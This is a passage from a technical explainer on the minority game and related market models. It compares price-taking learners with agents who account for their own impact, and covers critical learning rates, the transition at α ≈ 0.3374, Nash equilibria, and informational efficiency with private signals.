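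The possible gain, |mᵢ|(1 − |mᵢ|), is at most ¼, however many agents there are. The price takers' resting state is therefore always an approximate Nash equilibrium with ε = ¼. Here again, each agent has little to gain individually, although the group is far from its best equilibrium. If all 100 agents settled on their favourite sides, waste would fall from 42 to zero.

### Learning too fast

Price takers can also do much worse than toss coins, if they react too strongly to each round. Suppose that they all start at zero. They then always share the same preference, y, and in a large population A is close to N tanh y. The learning rule becomes

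y(t + 1) = y(t) − Γ tanh y(t).

For small y, tanh y is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies the preference by 1 − Γ. At Γ = 0.5, half of any deviation from zero disappears in one round. At Γ = 1.5, the preference overshoots zero, but each swing is half the size of the one before. Above a **critical learning rate** of 2, each swing is larger than the last, and the agents move away from coin-tossing.

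The swings stop growing when tanh y begins to level off. The preference then alternates between y and −y, so −y = y − Γ tanh y, or

2y = Γ tanh y.

For Γ = 2.5, the solution is y ≈ 0.888, which makes tanh y about 0.710. With 101 agents, A alternates between about +72 and −72. Roughly 86 agents crowd onto one side while 15 are on the other, and in the next round the numbers are reversed. The swing contributes N² tanh² y, or about 5,150, to the waste. The remaining randomness of individual choices adds N(1 − tanh² y), or about 50, for a total of roughly 5,200. (Marsili and Challet print N²y² for the swing, which would give about 8,000, but the aggregate is N tanh y.)

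| 101 agents | Typical split | Waste, σ² | Waste per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-aware agents in the long run | 51 to 50 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Slow price takers with identical starting scores | 56 to 45 | 101 | 1 |
| Price takers with identical starting scores and Γ = 2.5 | 86 to 15, alternating | about 5,200 | about 51 |

Faster learning increases waste even below the critical rate. At Γ = 1, price takers fully correct for the previous round's chance imbalance. That imbalance is already gone, so their correction adds an equal and opposite imbalance to the new round's chance imbalance, which doubles the waste to 2N. For agents who start alike, a similar calculation gives σ² ≈ 2N/(2 − Γ) for any Γ below 2. The waste of 101 in the table therefore applies to slow learners. At Γ = 0.1, it would be about 106.

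Differences between agents make the group more stable, because agents with strong leanings are less likely to change sides in response to one crowded round. De Martino and Marsili show that the critical learning rate is 2N/σ², where σ² is the waste when the agents learn slowly. For the 100 price takers who start with opposite leanings, this gives 200/42, or about 4.8, so a learning rate of 2.5 would not make them swing.

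For the same reason, impact-aware agents with Γ = 2.5 would swing at first and then stop. The correction keeps widening the differences between them, and the critical rate rises above 2.5 once the average of mᵢ² passes 0.2.

These swings are a separate problem from ignoring one's own impact. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) found the same instability among drivers choosing between two roads. Each driver is infinitely small and so has no impact to ignore, but the drivers can still overshoot together. In the table, only the difference between 1 and 101, when learning is slow, comes from whether agents count or ignore their own impact. The rise from 101 to about 5,200 comes from overreaction.

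Chotibut and colleagues also show that stability depends heavily on dividing the payoff by N in the learning rule. Their drivers respond to the full travel time, which grows with the number of drivers on the road. As a result, for any fixed learning rate, however small, traffic becomes unstable above some population size. In the minority game, if agents changed their preferences by 0.01A after each round, the effective Γ would be 0.01N, so the swings would start at about 200 agents.

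If the two roads are equally good, traffic settles into a regular alternation between them. In a very large population, almost everyone takes the same road on any given day, and travel times approach twice the optimum. If one road is better, enough traffic makes the daily flows chaotic, and they never settle into a repeating pattern. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends these findings to a wider family of learning rules.

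Even in chaos, the long-run average number of drivers on each road is exactly the equilibrium number. Someone who checked only the averages would think the drivers had learned to share the roads perfectly. The two-option minority game behaves the same way, with an unevenness of zero but a waste of about 5,200.

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a rare disruption, such as an accident, to one of two routes and gives the drivers a shared memory of the risk. The equilibrium can then be stable, so drivers who start close to it settle there, but others may end up in permanent cycles or chaos, depending on where they start.

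### How long the correction takes

When agents start alike and learn slowly, they balance the two sides within about 1/Γ rounds. They take much longer to split into those who always choose +1 and those who always choose −1.

Once the sides balance, Σⱼmⱼ is zero, and agent i's preference changes by (Γη/N) tanh yᵢ per round on average. A small preference therefore grows exponentially at a rate of Γη/N, becoming about 2.7 times as large every N/(Γη) rounds. For 101 fully impact-aware agents with Γ = 0.1, the sides balance in about 10 rounds, while a small preference takes 1,010 rounds to grow by that factor.

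If all preferences start at exactly zero, the first differences must arise by chance, which takes even longer. In this example, a typical preference takes nearly four growth periods, or about 3,800 rounds, to reach a size of 1. In general, the number of periods increases with the logarithm of N.

Over a fixed number of rounds, the gap between slow price takers and impact-aware agents therefore shrinks toward zero as the population grows, because the correction can shift a preference by at most ΓηT/N in T rounds. If a million commuters choose between two roads every day for a year, with Γ = 0.1 and η = 1, the correction changes each commuter's probability of taking a given road by less than 0.002 percentage points. If they all start with a 50% chance of taking each road, their probabilities are still very close to 50% at the end of the year.

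If the population size N stays fixed while the number of rounds grows, the gap reaches its full size. Waste per agent stays near 1 for slow price takers who start alike, but for impact-aware agents it falls to 1/N if N is odd and to zero if N is even. The result therefore depends on whether N or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Marsili and Challet measure time in units of N rounds, so agents in a larger population get proportionally more rounds to learn.

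Whether the long run matters in practice depends on how often the agents choose. With a million agents and Γ = 0.1, one growth period is 10 million rounds. That is about 27,000 years for commuters who choose once a day, but under three hours for computers that choose between two network links a thousand times a second.

The waiting time also explains how a tiny correction can have a large effect. De Martino and Marsili report that collective behaviour changes abruptly as soon as η is above zero. This change is in where the agents end up. With η = 0.01 they reach the same nearly even split as with η = 1, but take about a hundred times as long.

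Raising the learning rate shortens the wait only up to a point. Just below the critical rate of 2, a growth period still lasts about N/2 rounds, and above that rate, agents who start alike begin to swing together. The wait comes from this way of keeping score, and other rules can be much faster. Chakraborti and colleagues describe one in which winners stay put and losers switch with a probability of order 1/N. It reaches a nearly even split in about log N rounds, but the agents need to know N.

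### The scale at which a gap remains

Even in the long run, the gap is visible only on some scales. The table compares impact-aware agents with slow price takers who start alike. Each population has an odd number of agents, close to 100, 10,000 or a million.

| Number of agents | Typical imbalance, share of N: price takers | Typical imbalance, share of N: impact-aware agents | Waste per agent: price takers | Waste per agent: impact-aware agents |
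|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.000001 |

The imbalance as a share of the population, A/N, goes to zero for both price takers and impact-aware agents. By this measure, their two states converge in a large population, as the theorems about large markets suggest. But waste per agent, σ²/N, does not shrink for the price takers, because their imbalance grows like √N, so its square grows like N.

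Chotibut and colleagues' two-road example illustrates what this means for an individual. Suppose a trip takes as many minutes as there are drivers on the road. If N drivers split evenly, everyone's trip takes N/2 minutes. If each driver instead chooses a road by tossing a coin, the average trip takes (N + 1)/2 minutes, which is half a minute longer whether there are a hundred drivers or a million. Coin-tossing lengthens the average trip by only 1 part in N, so a study that compared total travel times in a large city would detect no difference.

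The minority game leaves out the N/2 minutes that nobody can avoid and counts only the imbalance, so the difference stays visible in its payoffs. The imbalance also matters to anyone who has to provide spare capacity. With a million users on two servers, coin-tossing typically puts about 500 more users on one server than an even split would. If users accounted for their own impact, the excess would be at most one.

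The swings of fast price takers remain visible on all of these scales. At Γ = 2.5, the imbalance is about 71% of the population, whatever its size, and the average trip takes about 50% longer than with an even split.

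## Many situations and many agents: the minority game

The two-option game has a single situation. In the full minority game, the number of situations, P, can grow in proportion to the number of agents, N, so that α = P/N stays fixed. The difference in waste per agent between price takers and impact-aware agents then does not shrink as the population grows.

### Strategies as lists of actions

In every round, all agents see the same situation, which chance picks from P equally likely ones. Each agent holds S strategies, and before the game begins a coin toss decides which action, +1 or −1, each strategy prescribes in each situation. With two strategies and four situations, an agent might hold these:

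| Situation | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 |

In situations 1 and 3 this agent has no choice, because both strategies call for the same action. Two random strategies agree in about half of all situations.

Payoffs are as before: an agent that takes action a receives −aA. After each round, the score of strategy s changes by

(1/P)(−aₛA + η·[1 if the agent played s, 0 otherwise]),

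where aₛ is the action that s prescribes for the situation that came up. The first term is the price taker's estimate of what s would have earned, and the second is the bonus for the strategy in use. Agents choose between their strategies by score, as before.

If agents could learn a separate action for every situation, the game would amount to P copies of the two-option game. Marsili and colleagues justify restricting agents to a few strategies by the effort that anything more elaborate would take, and they concede that this suits deciding whether to visit a bar better than trading in a financial market.

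### How a term of size 1 competes with one of size √N

In a single round, the aggregate A is of order √N and the agent's contribution is 1. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, put the relative difference between the two ways of keeping score at about 1/√N. But a strategy's score reflects its average performance over all P situations, and averaging shrinks the aggregate and the agent's contribution by very different amounts.

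In each situation, A has a long-run average, positive in some situations and negative in others. By the definition of unevenness, H, the typical size of these averages is √H. A strategy that an agent holds but does not play gains where its action opposes the average and loses where the two match. Because the strategy's entries are random, these gains and losses mostly cancel, and their sum over P situations is only about √P × √H. Dividing by P gives a typical average gain or loss of √(H/P). As long as H is positive, both H and P grow in proportion to N, so √(H/P) does not grow with the population.

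The agent's own contribution does not cancel. The square of the action that the played strategy prescribes is 1 in every situation, so its average over all situations is also 1.

The table shows the sizes for price takers with two strategies each and as many situations as agents (α = 1).

| Number of agents | Typical size of A in one round | Typical gain or loss of a strategy, averaged over situations | Agent's own contribution, averaged over situations |
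|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 590 | 0.39 | 1 |

In Cournot's market, however, a firm sells at much the same positive price in every round, so averaging over more rounds does not shrink the price, and the firm's own effect on it stays negligible relative to the price itself.

### Why unused strategies look better than they are

A price taker credits an unused strategy with what it would have earned at the recorded value of A. If the agent had played that strategy, its own action would have made the recommended side more crowded and lowered its payoff by 1 on average. The recorded A instead includes the action the agent took, which matches the unused strategy's action about half the time and so doesn't change that strategy's credited payoff on average. An unused strategy therefore looks about one payoff unit better than it would be in use,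 while the strategy in use is credited with its true payoff.

Suppose that, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, an agent would earn −0.6 per round from its better strategy and −1.0 from its worse one. A price taker that always played the better strategy would record −0.6 for it and about 0 for the other, so it would switch. The two scores change at the same rate only when the agent plays the better strategy in 70% of rounds, which earns it −0.72 per round on average.

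In general, if the better strategy is ahead by d when in use, the agent plays it in a share

f = ½ + d/(2(1 − η))

of rounds, or always if this formula gives more than 1. With d = 0.4, the share rises from 70% at η = 0 to 90% at η = 0.5 and 100% from η = 0.6 on, and the agent's average payoff improves from −0.72 to −0.64 and then to −0.60. Marsili and colleagues show that the payoff never falls as η rises towards 1, provided that the others' behaviour stays the same. Above η = 1 the agent overdoes the correction. It still settles on one strategy, but which one depends on its starting scores and on luck, and it may be the worse one.

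Physicists knew a similar effect from spin glasses, alloys in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and random forces between the atoms push them to point the same way or opposite ways. Each atom's direction influences the other atoms, which then act back on it. This feedback always depends on the atom's own direction, while the pushes that originate elsewhere vary in sign. A theory that treats each atom as responding to the average push of all the others has to subtract the feedback, even though it is small, using a correction called the Onsager reaction term. De Martino and Marsili draw the parallel in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, noting that an agent's own contribution to A is perfectly correlated with its action, whereas other agents' contributions are uncorrelated with it.

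Reversing the payoffs supports this account. Challet and Marsili note in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that if the majority won instead, an agent's own contribution would make the strategy it is using look better rather than worse. Each agent would then stick to one strategy, even as a price taker.

### What the two kinds of learner minimise

Let πₛ be the probability that an agent plays strategy s. Over many rounds, the score of s drifts in proportion to −(average of aₛA) + ηπₛ. As in the two-option game, this drift points down the slope of a single quantity that depends on everyone's behaviour:

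H_η = H − η × (sum of πₛ² over all agents and strategies).

To see what H_η has to do with waste, split waste into its two sources. In a large population,

σ² = H + (sum over agents of 1 − Σₛπₛ²).

The second part comes from agents who switch between strategies. An agent that divides its rounds 70 to 30 adds 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42 to the total waste, and an agent that always plays the same strategy adds nothing. At η = 1, H_η equals σ² − N, and at η = 0 it is simply H. The result is therefore the same as with two options: fully impact-aware agents minimise waste, and price takers minimise unevenness. For weights in between, Chakraborti and colleagues write the minimised quantity as (1 − η)H + ησ², which is the same thing up to a constant. (The 2006 review by De Martino and Marsili prints the correction with the opposite sign, which conflicts with its own formula for waste.)

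The two quantities also differ in their minima. H is an average of squares, so it has either a single minimum or one connected flat region of minima. The waste σ² has many separate local minima. At each of these, every agent always plays just one of its own strategies, and the result is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which agents choose among the strategies they hold.

### Price takers and the transition at α = 0.3374

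When each agent has two strategies, about half of the agents have no choice in any given situation because both of their strategies prescribe the same action. Their actions create a random imbalance of about √(N/2). The remaining agents can offset it on average by favoring strategies that oppose it, but favoring a strategy that reduces the imbalance in one situation may increase it in another.

Removing the systematic imbalance in every situation means solving P equations, one per situation, with N unknowns, one lean per agent. If leans had no limit, one agent per situation would be enough. But an agent can at most play one strategy all the time, and then it has nothing left to adjust and is what physicists call "frozen". Chakraborti and colleagues explain the transition by counting the agents who still switch strategies. H reaches zero when there are as many of these agents as situations.

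The exact solution for large populations takes a few lines. Let m be the difference between the probabilities with which an agent plays its two strategies, let Q be the average of m² over all agents, and let w be the share of agents who still switch. For a number ζ (zeta) that depends on α,

- w = the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −ζ and ζ
- Q = 1 − w + w/ζ² − √(2/π)·e^(−ζ²/2)/ζ
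- α = (1 + Q)ζ²
- χ = w/(α − w)
- H/N = (1 + Q)/(2(1 + χ)²)
- σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2.

(Chakraborti and colleagues misprint the exponent as −ζ².) χ (chi) measures how strongly the agents' choices respond to a small push. When w = α, χ becomes infinite and H is zero. This happens at a **critical ratio** of α_c = 0.3374, or about three agents per situation. At that point 34% of the agents still switch and the other 66% are frozen.

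Above α_c, H is positive, which leaves opportunities for a newcomer with the right strategy. As more agents join and exploit these opportunities, both H and waste per agent fall. At α_c, H reaches zero and waste per agent is 0.11, compared with 1 when agents choose by coin toss. Below α_c, H stays at zero, but waste per agent rises again if agents start without preferences.

Starting beliefs affect the outcome only below α_c. Above it, H has a single minimum, which price takers reach from any starting scores. Below it, there are more free leans than equations, so a continuous range of states has H = 0, and learning stops at whichever one it reaches first. At α = 0.079, or about 13 agents per situation, the theory gives a waste per agent of about 0.46 for slow learners who start without preferences and about 0.03 for agents who start with very strong ones. Strong initial preferences freeze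 most agents from the outset, which removes most of the waste from switching.

The learning rate, too, matters only below α_c, where fast price takers overreact much as they do in the two-option game. Challet and Marsili found in simulations that when a situation comes up again, agents tend to do the opposite of what they did last time, so the pattern repeats about every 2P rounds. Waste per agent then rises far above 1 and grows with the number of agents.

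Simulations of moderate size blur the transition. Chakraborti and colleagues show that waste is lowest closer to α = 0.4, and they estimate that the blurred region narrows only as N^(−1/4), so the population must grow 10,000-fold to narrow it tenfold.

### More strategies, more crowding

For agents with S strategies, Marsili and colleagues find

α_c(S) ≈ S/2 − 0.6626.

The formula fits their numerical solutions very closely, and they suspect it may be exact but could not prove it. The critical ratio is 0.34 with two strategies, 0.84 with three and 1.34 with four. At the transition, agents use about half their strategies.

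Suppose there are as many situations as agents, so α = 1. With three strategies each, price takers are above their critical ratio and some openings remain. A single agent could gain by considering a fourth strategy, since it would have a better chance of matching those openings. If every agent does this, the critical ratio rises above 1 and the openings disappear. With still more strategies, waste per agent rises back towards 1, the level it would have if agents tossed coins. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each person's sensible use of a shared resource ruins it for everyone.

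### The Nash equilibria

For agents who fully correct for their own impact, extra strategies help everyone. Marsili and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on waste in a Nash equilibrium:

σ²/N ≥ (1 − z(S)/√α)² if α is above z(S)², and 0 otherwise.

Here z(S) is the expected value of the largest of S standard normal variables. It measures how good the best of S random strategies is likely to be. With two strategies, z = 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so at α = 1 the bound is (1 − 0.564)² ≈ 0.19. With three strategies the bound drops to about 0.02, and with four it is zero.

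Simulations of learners in games with 128 situations, averaged over 100 random draws of the strategies, showed that the bound is a good approximation to the waste in a typical equilibrium, especially for small S. The next table compares the bound with the exact solution for price takers who have two strategies each.

| α | Frozen price takers | H/N, price takers | σ²/N, price takers | σ²/N, lower bound for Nash equilibria |
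|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3374 | 66% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.63 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

None of these figures depends on N. At α = 1, price takers waste about 0.35 per agent whether there are a thousand of them or a billion, and agents in a Nash equilibrium waste little more than 0.19. As in the two-option game, the difference appears in waste per agent and not in the share of agents on each side. The difference slowly shrinks toward zero as α becomes very large, because agents with only a few random strategies each cannot coordinate well when situations far outnumber agents.

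As agents join a game with a fixed number of situations, waste per agent can fall and then rise again for price takers, while in a Nash equilibrium it only falls. The bound reaches zero at α = 1/π, or about 0.32, but this is too optimistic. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* uses a better approximation, in which waste per agent in the best equilibrium reaches zero only at α ≈ 0.09, or about 11 agents per situation.

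In the same paper, De Martino and Marsili calculate that with two strategies per agent, the average number of equilibria grows exponentially with N. By their formula, it is roughly e^(0.21N) at α = 1, or about a billion equilibria for 100 agents. As α approaches zero, the growth approaches 2^N, the number of ways N agents can each pick one of two strategies. A complete enumeration of games with up to 20 agents agreed well with the calculation. Which equilibrium the learners reach depends on their starting scores.

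### When the agents create the situations themselves

In the original game, the situation is the record of which side won the last few rounds, so the agents produce it themselves instead of having it drawn at random. This makes little difference for price takers. Enough of them keep switching at random that every possible record continues to occur, though above α_c some occur more often than others.

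This feedback makes a large difference for fully impact-aware agents. Once they are all frozen, each record always leads to the same winning side and so to the same next record, and the sequence settles into a loop. Marsili and colleagues found in simulations that the number of records in the loop is proportional to √P. If it were exactly √P, a group of 1,024 agents who remember ten rounds would have 1,024 possible records but would eventually see only about 32 of them. The effective α would fall from 1 to about 0.03, and the waste per agent would fall too. The feedback widens the gap between the two kinds of agent because only the impact-aware ones benefit from it.

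### From no correction to full correction

Marsili and colleagues also varied η between these extremes, with two strategies per agent. They simulated the game and separately minimised H_η numerically, at α ≈ 0.63, above the critical ratio, and at α ≈ 0.079, well below it.

At α ≈ 0.63, waste changed smoothly as η passed through zero, but at α ≈ 0.079 it dropped abruptly as soon as η became positive. In the approximate theory, waste for slow learners without starting preferences drops from about 0.46 per agent to zero. The correction also stops fast learners from overreacting, so their waste can drop by several orders of magnitude. The simulations and the minimisation agreed well for η between about −0.2 and 0.5. Marsili and colleagues attribute the discrepancies outside that range to the limited size of the simulated populations.

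The jump occurs because H is flat at its minimum below α_c. Many states have H = 0, some with agents who switch constantly and others with agents who hardly switch at all, and price takers have no incentive to move from one to another. The correction term in H_η favours the states in which agents stick to one strategy, and even a very small positive η is enough to move the agents all the way to those states. Above α_c, H curves upward around its minimum, so a small η shifts the minimum only slightly.

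The penalty on a strategy in use would be 1 if nobody reacted when an agent settled on it, but the other agents adjust to any lasting change and offset part of it. In *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game*, Heimel and De Martino derive equations for large populations in which the remaining penalty is 1/(1 + χ). For price takers at α = 1, it is about 0.43. As α falls to α_c, χ becomes infinite and the penalty vanishes, because the others offset the agent's impact completely. Nobody offsets the bonus η, because it appears only in the agent's own scores. At α_c, even a tiny bonus therefore makes the agent stick to whichever strategy it favours.

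### The boundary between one outcome and many

For two strategies per agent, a line in the plane of α and η separates games with a single long-run state from games with many. On the line,

1 − φ = α(1 − √η)²,

where φ is the share of frozen agents. According to Heimel and De Martino's equations, this share is the same all along the line, about 66%, so 1 − φ equals α_c and the condition becomes

η = (1 − √(α_c/α))².

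At α = 0.63, an impact weight η of about 0.07 is enough to produce many states. The required weight is 0.18 at α = 1 and about 0.50 at α = 4. It is zero at α_c, and below α_c any positive η leads to many states.

Above α_c, crossing the line does not change waste abruptly. Just beyond it, starting scores begin to matter, but some agents still switch. With a larger η, or fewer situations per agent, all agents are frozen. Increasing η further then does not change the waste in the best available state, which equals the waste under full correction. Partial correction can therefore be as good as full correction, and the amount needed depends on the number of situations per agent. For α below about 0.09, any positive η is enough.

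*Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* had earlier put the low end of the line at α = 1. Heimel and De Martino traced this to an error in the last step of the calculation and corrected it. They also tested the boundary by running two copies of a 450-agent game from slightly different starting points. As the games approached the boundary, the copies started to end up in different states. When the small disturbance came after 500 steps instead, the copies ended up in the same state.

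### What rests on calculation and what on simulation

Most of these numbers come from the replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses. It is used here to find the minimum of H for a typical random draw of strategies. Physicists treat H as an energy and define Z, a sum over all possible states whose logarithm gives the minimum energy in the limit of zero temperature. They then need to average log Z over all draws, which is very hard to do directly. The average of Zⁿ is much easier to compute, because for a whole number n it describes n copies, or replicas, of the same game. The method calculates this average for whole numbers and then lets n shrink to zero, where (Zⁿ − 1)/n becomes log Z.

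That last step is not rigorous, and the simplest version also assumes that all replicas resemble each other equally. This assumption holds for price takers, since H has one valley. It fails when there are many separate minima, because different replicas can settle in different ones. Physicists call this "replica symmetry breaking", and it begins at the boundary described above. For η = 1 it occurs at every α, so the waste figures for Nash equilibria are approximations. De Martino and Marsili's improved version allows two degrees of resemblance between replicas and matches simulations closely, but they expect an exact answer to need infinitely many.

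A second method, generating functionals, follows the learning process itself and does not need a quantity that the agents minimise. *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game* applies it to price takers in a simplified "batch" version, in which agents update their scores only after averaging over all situations. In a very large population, the game reduces to equations for one representative agent with random noise and a memory of its past. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this method the more rigorous of the two, and it reproduces all the replica formulas for price takers above α_c. They report that the original game has still not been fully analysed below α_c.

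Heimel and De Martino extended the method to agents who correct for their impact. Their equations for learning over time are exact for the batch game as N goes to infinity. To find where learning ends up, they also assumed that the game settles into a steady state and that the effects of small early disturbances eventually die out. Their predictions matched simulations up to the boundary but failed beyond it, where those effects persist. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) gives each agent its own impact weight, drawn at random before the game starts. The population then reduces to a family of representative agents, one for each value of η.

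Galla, in *Statistical Mechanics of Dilute Batch Minority Games with Random External Information*, found the same kind of lasting memory in a game where each agent interacts with only some of the others. The memory again starts exactly where replica symmetry breaks.

Other researchers changed the game to make it easier to solve. In "spherical" minority games, agents can combine their two strategies in any proportion, subject to a limit on the population as a whole. Galla and Sherrington's *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking* calculates waste in such a game exactly wherever the outcome does not depend on the starting point, and examines how impact correction shifts the boundaries between the game's phases. *Market response to external events and interventions in spherical minority games* (2008) adds outside disturbances to the total. In every case it considers,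 the correction enlarges the range of conditions in which agents freeze, and full correction eliminates the phase in which the market oscillates.

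## A market where each trader holds private information

In the minority game, all agents see the same situation and choose between actions of a fixed size. Berg and colleagues model a market in which the situation determines what an asset will pay. Each trader has only a private clue about the situation and decides how much to invest. The two equilibria still differ when this market is large, but traders who account for their own impact now reach a single equilibrium instead of one of very many, as in the minority game.

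### The market

N traders compete for N units of one asset. In every round, one of P equally likely states of the world occurs, and α is again P/N. Each state has its own return, R, the amount a unit of the asset pays at the end of the round. Returns average 1 euro and typically deviate from it by s/√N, where s measures how variable they are. With 10,000 traders and s = 1, most returns lie within a cent or two of 1 euro.

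Before the first round, a coin toss for each trader and each state determines whether that trader will see a plus or a minus in that state. A signal rules out about half of the states but has no built-in meaning. By chance, average returns are slightly higher or slightly lower in the states where a trader sees a plus than in those where it sees a minus, and the trader has to learn which from experience.

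The trader sees the signal and then, before knowing the price, invests an amount z⁺ or z⁻, which can be zero but not negative. The price, p, is total investment divided by N, much as at Shapley and Shubik's trading posts. A trader who invests z euros receives z/p units of the asset and gains z(R/p − 1). Traders have no budget limit.

Returns vary by only 1/√N because prices cannot vary by more. In each state a different random half of the traders sees a plus, so the differences between each trader's two investments largely cancel across the market and move the price by about 1/√N. The number of states, P, grows in proportion to N because P equations have to hold for prices to equal returns in every state, and the traders have 2N amounts to adjust.

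Economists call a market informationally efficient with respect to some piece of information if announcing it publicly would not change prices. Strong efficiency means that prices would not change even if everything the traders privately know were announced. Each trader can tell at most two groups of states apart, but together the traders almost certainly know the state. With N traders and P states, the chance that some pair of states looks the same to all of them is at most P(P − 1)/2^(N+1), which is about one in a trillion for 50 traders and 50 states. Strong efficiency therefore requires the price to equal the return in every state.

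### Why private signals make impact matter

In a competitive equilibrium, each trader chooses the best z⁺ and z⁻ at prices it takes as given. If R/p − 1 were positive on average over the states with a plus, a price taker would invest without limit whenever it saw a plus. In equilibrium this average is therefore zero for any signal on which the trader invests, and zero or negative for the others, so price takers only break even. In a Nash equilibrium, a trader takes into account that investing x would make the price p₋ᵢ + x/N, where p₋ᵢ is the contribution of all the other traders.

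Suppose first that the signals carry no information, because every trader sees a plus in every state. Price takers bid the price up to the average return of 1. An impact-aware trader stops when the expected gain on another euro, 1/p − 1, equals z/(Np²), the loss from raising the price it pays on the z euros it has already invested. Since all traders invest the same amount, z = p, and the Nash price is 1 − 1/N. With 10,000 traders, the gap is 0.0001 euros, a hundredth of the typical variation in returns. The distance between the two sets of prices, measured as the square root of the sum of squared gaps over all states, shrinks like 1/√N.

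A trader who ignores its own impact on the price ignores an effect as large as the advantage its private signal gives it, as Caccioli and Marsili (2010) show in *Information Efficiency and Financial Stability*. The average return over the states where a trader sees a plus typically differs from the overall average by s/√(NP), which is of order 1/N. With 10,000 traders, 10,000 states and s = 1, this difference is 0.0001 euros. The trader raises the price by the same amount when it invests one euro.

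Prices and returns are both close to 1, so R/p − 1 is almost equal to R − p. Under this approximation, a price taker invests until the average of R − p over the states with a given signal is zero, while an impact-aware trader stops when that average is z/N.

### What the traders minimise

Berg and colleagues also let the traders learn. Each trader has a propensity to invest for each signal, and invests more when the propensity is higher. After every round, the propensity for the signal that the trader saw changes by

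Γ[(R − p) − ηz/N],

where Γ is the learning rate and η the impact weight. Now consider the quantity

H_η = Σ(R − p)² + η(α/2N) Σ[(z⁺)² + (z⁻)²].

The first sum runs over the states and the second over the traders. The first term, H, is the squared distance between prices and returns. It has the same role as unevenness in the minority game, but is a sum over states rather than an average.

If a trader raises z⁺ slightly, the price rises by 1/N of that amount in every state where the trader sees a plus. The first term then changes at a rate of −2/N times the sum of R − p over those states, and the second at a rate of ηαz⁺/N. Comparing this with the learning rule, and remembering that a plus comes up in half of the rounds, gives

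average change in the propensity for a plus = −(Γ/2α) ∂H_η/∂z⁺.

Traders who learn slowly therefore lower H_η until it reaches its minimum. This minimum is a competitive equilibrium when η = 0 and a Nash equilibrium when η = 1. Berg and colleagues sketch the proof, which relies on the approximation R/p − 1 ≈ R − p, and support the result with simulations.

The gap persists because the two terms of H_η remain of the same order as the market grows. The first is a sum of P squares, each of order 1/N, so it is of order α. The second is α/2N times a sum of 2N squares, each of order 1, so it is also of order α.

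The second term can hardly change the average level of investment. If all traders invested 1% too little, the price would be 1% too low in every state. With a million traders and s = 1, this error would be ten times the typical variation in returns, and the first term would far outweigh the second. But a single trader who reacts less strongly to its signal changes the price by only about 1/N, up in some states and down in others. The first term opposes such a change only weakly, so the second term can cause it. When all traders react less strongly, their changes add up to a difference of order 1/√N in the typical state.

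A price taker would still gain very little by taking its own effect on the price into account. If it invests z when it sees a plus, its best move is to halve that investment, like the Cournot firm among price takers. This would earn it z²/(8N) per round, or 0.00005 euros for an investment of 2 euros in a market with 10,000 traders. The competitive equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with a very small ε, but only because everything a signal can earn is equally small. In the Nash equilibrium, each trader earns on the order of 1/N per round.

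### A threshold for price takers

The price takers' problem resembles fitting a curve to data. Suppose a trader invests x + y on a plus signal and x − y on a minus, where x is its average investment over the two signals and y is its **lean**. The N traders' leans are the adjustable parameters, and the deviations of the P returns from their average are the data. When there are more states than traders (P > N) and nothing restricts the leans, they can match a fraction N/P of the variation in returns. The remaining fraction, 1 − N/P = 1 − 1/α, is missing from prices. It is 75% at α = 4 and 50% at α = 2.

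If this continued, prices would match returns exactly once there were as many traders as states. But investments cannot be negative, so a trader's lean cannot exceed x in size, and x averages 1 euro because the average price has to equal the average return. As states become fewer relative to traders, price takers lean more strongly. At

α = 1 + (2/π)s²,

the average size of a lean reaches 1 euro. For s = 1 this happens at α ≈ 1.64. Above this point every price taker invests on both signals. Just below it, nobody does: each trader invests on one signal only or stays out altogether.

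The share of traders who stay out then grows as α falls. De Martino and Galla studied the same market in *Dynamics of adaptive agents with asymmetric information* (2005) and showed that H reaches zero when there are as many investing traders as states. A similar condition applies to the agents who still switch strategies in the minority game. Below the critical ratio α_c, at which H reaches zero, the price equals the return in every state, and the market is informationally efficient in the strong sense.

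| Variability of returns, s | Critical ratio, α_c | Traders needed per state | Traders who stay out at α_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 61% |

The figures follow from De Martino and Galla's formula for the critical ratio. (The preprint of Berg and colleagues' paper omits a square in the corresponding formula, which would put the critical ratio for s = 1 at about 0.32.) Efficiency requires more traders when returns vary more, because traders then reach the limit on their leans sooner.

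Below α_c, many different sets of investments produce the same prices. The set the traders reach depends on their initial propensities, and small changes in returns can greatly shift their investments.

Caccioli and Marsili find that this efficiency is fragile. They add a small cost for using private information, so informed traders invest only if returns exceed prices by a margin. With any such cost, prices no longer match returns exactly. They also add an uninformed trader, who follows an unrelated public signal and does not pay the cost. This trader invests almost nothing far above α_c but takes a sizeable share of the market near α_c, where the profits from private information no longer cover its cost. Caccioli and Marsili suggest that efficient markets may therefore be more prone to bubbles, although the uninformed trader in their model does not destabilise prices.

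### No threshold for impact-aware traders

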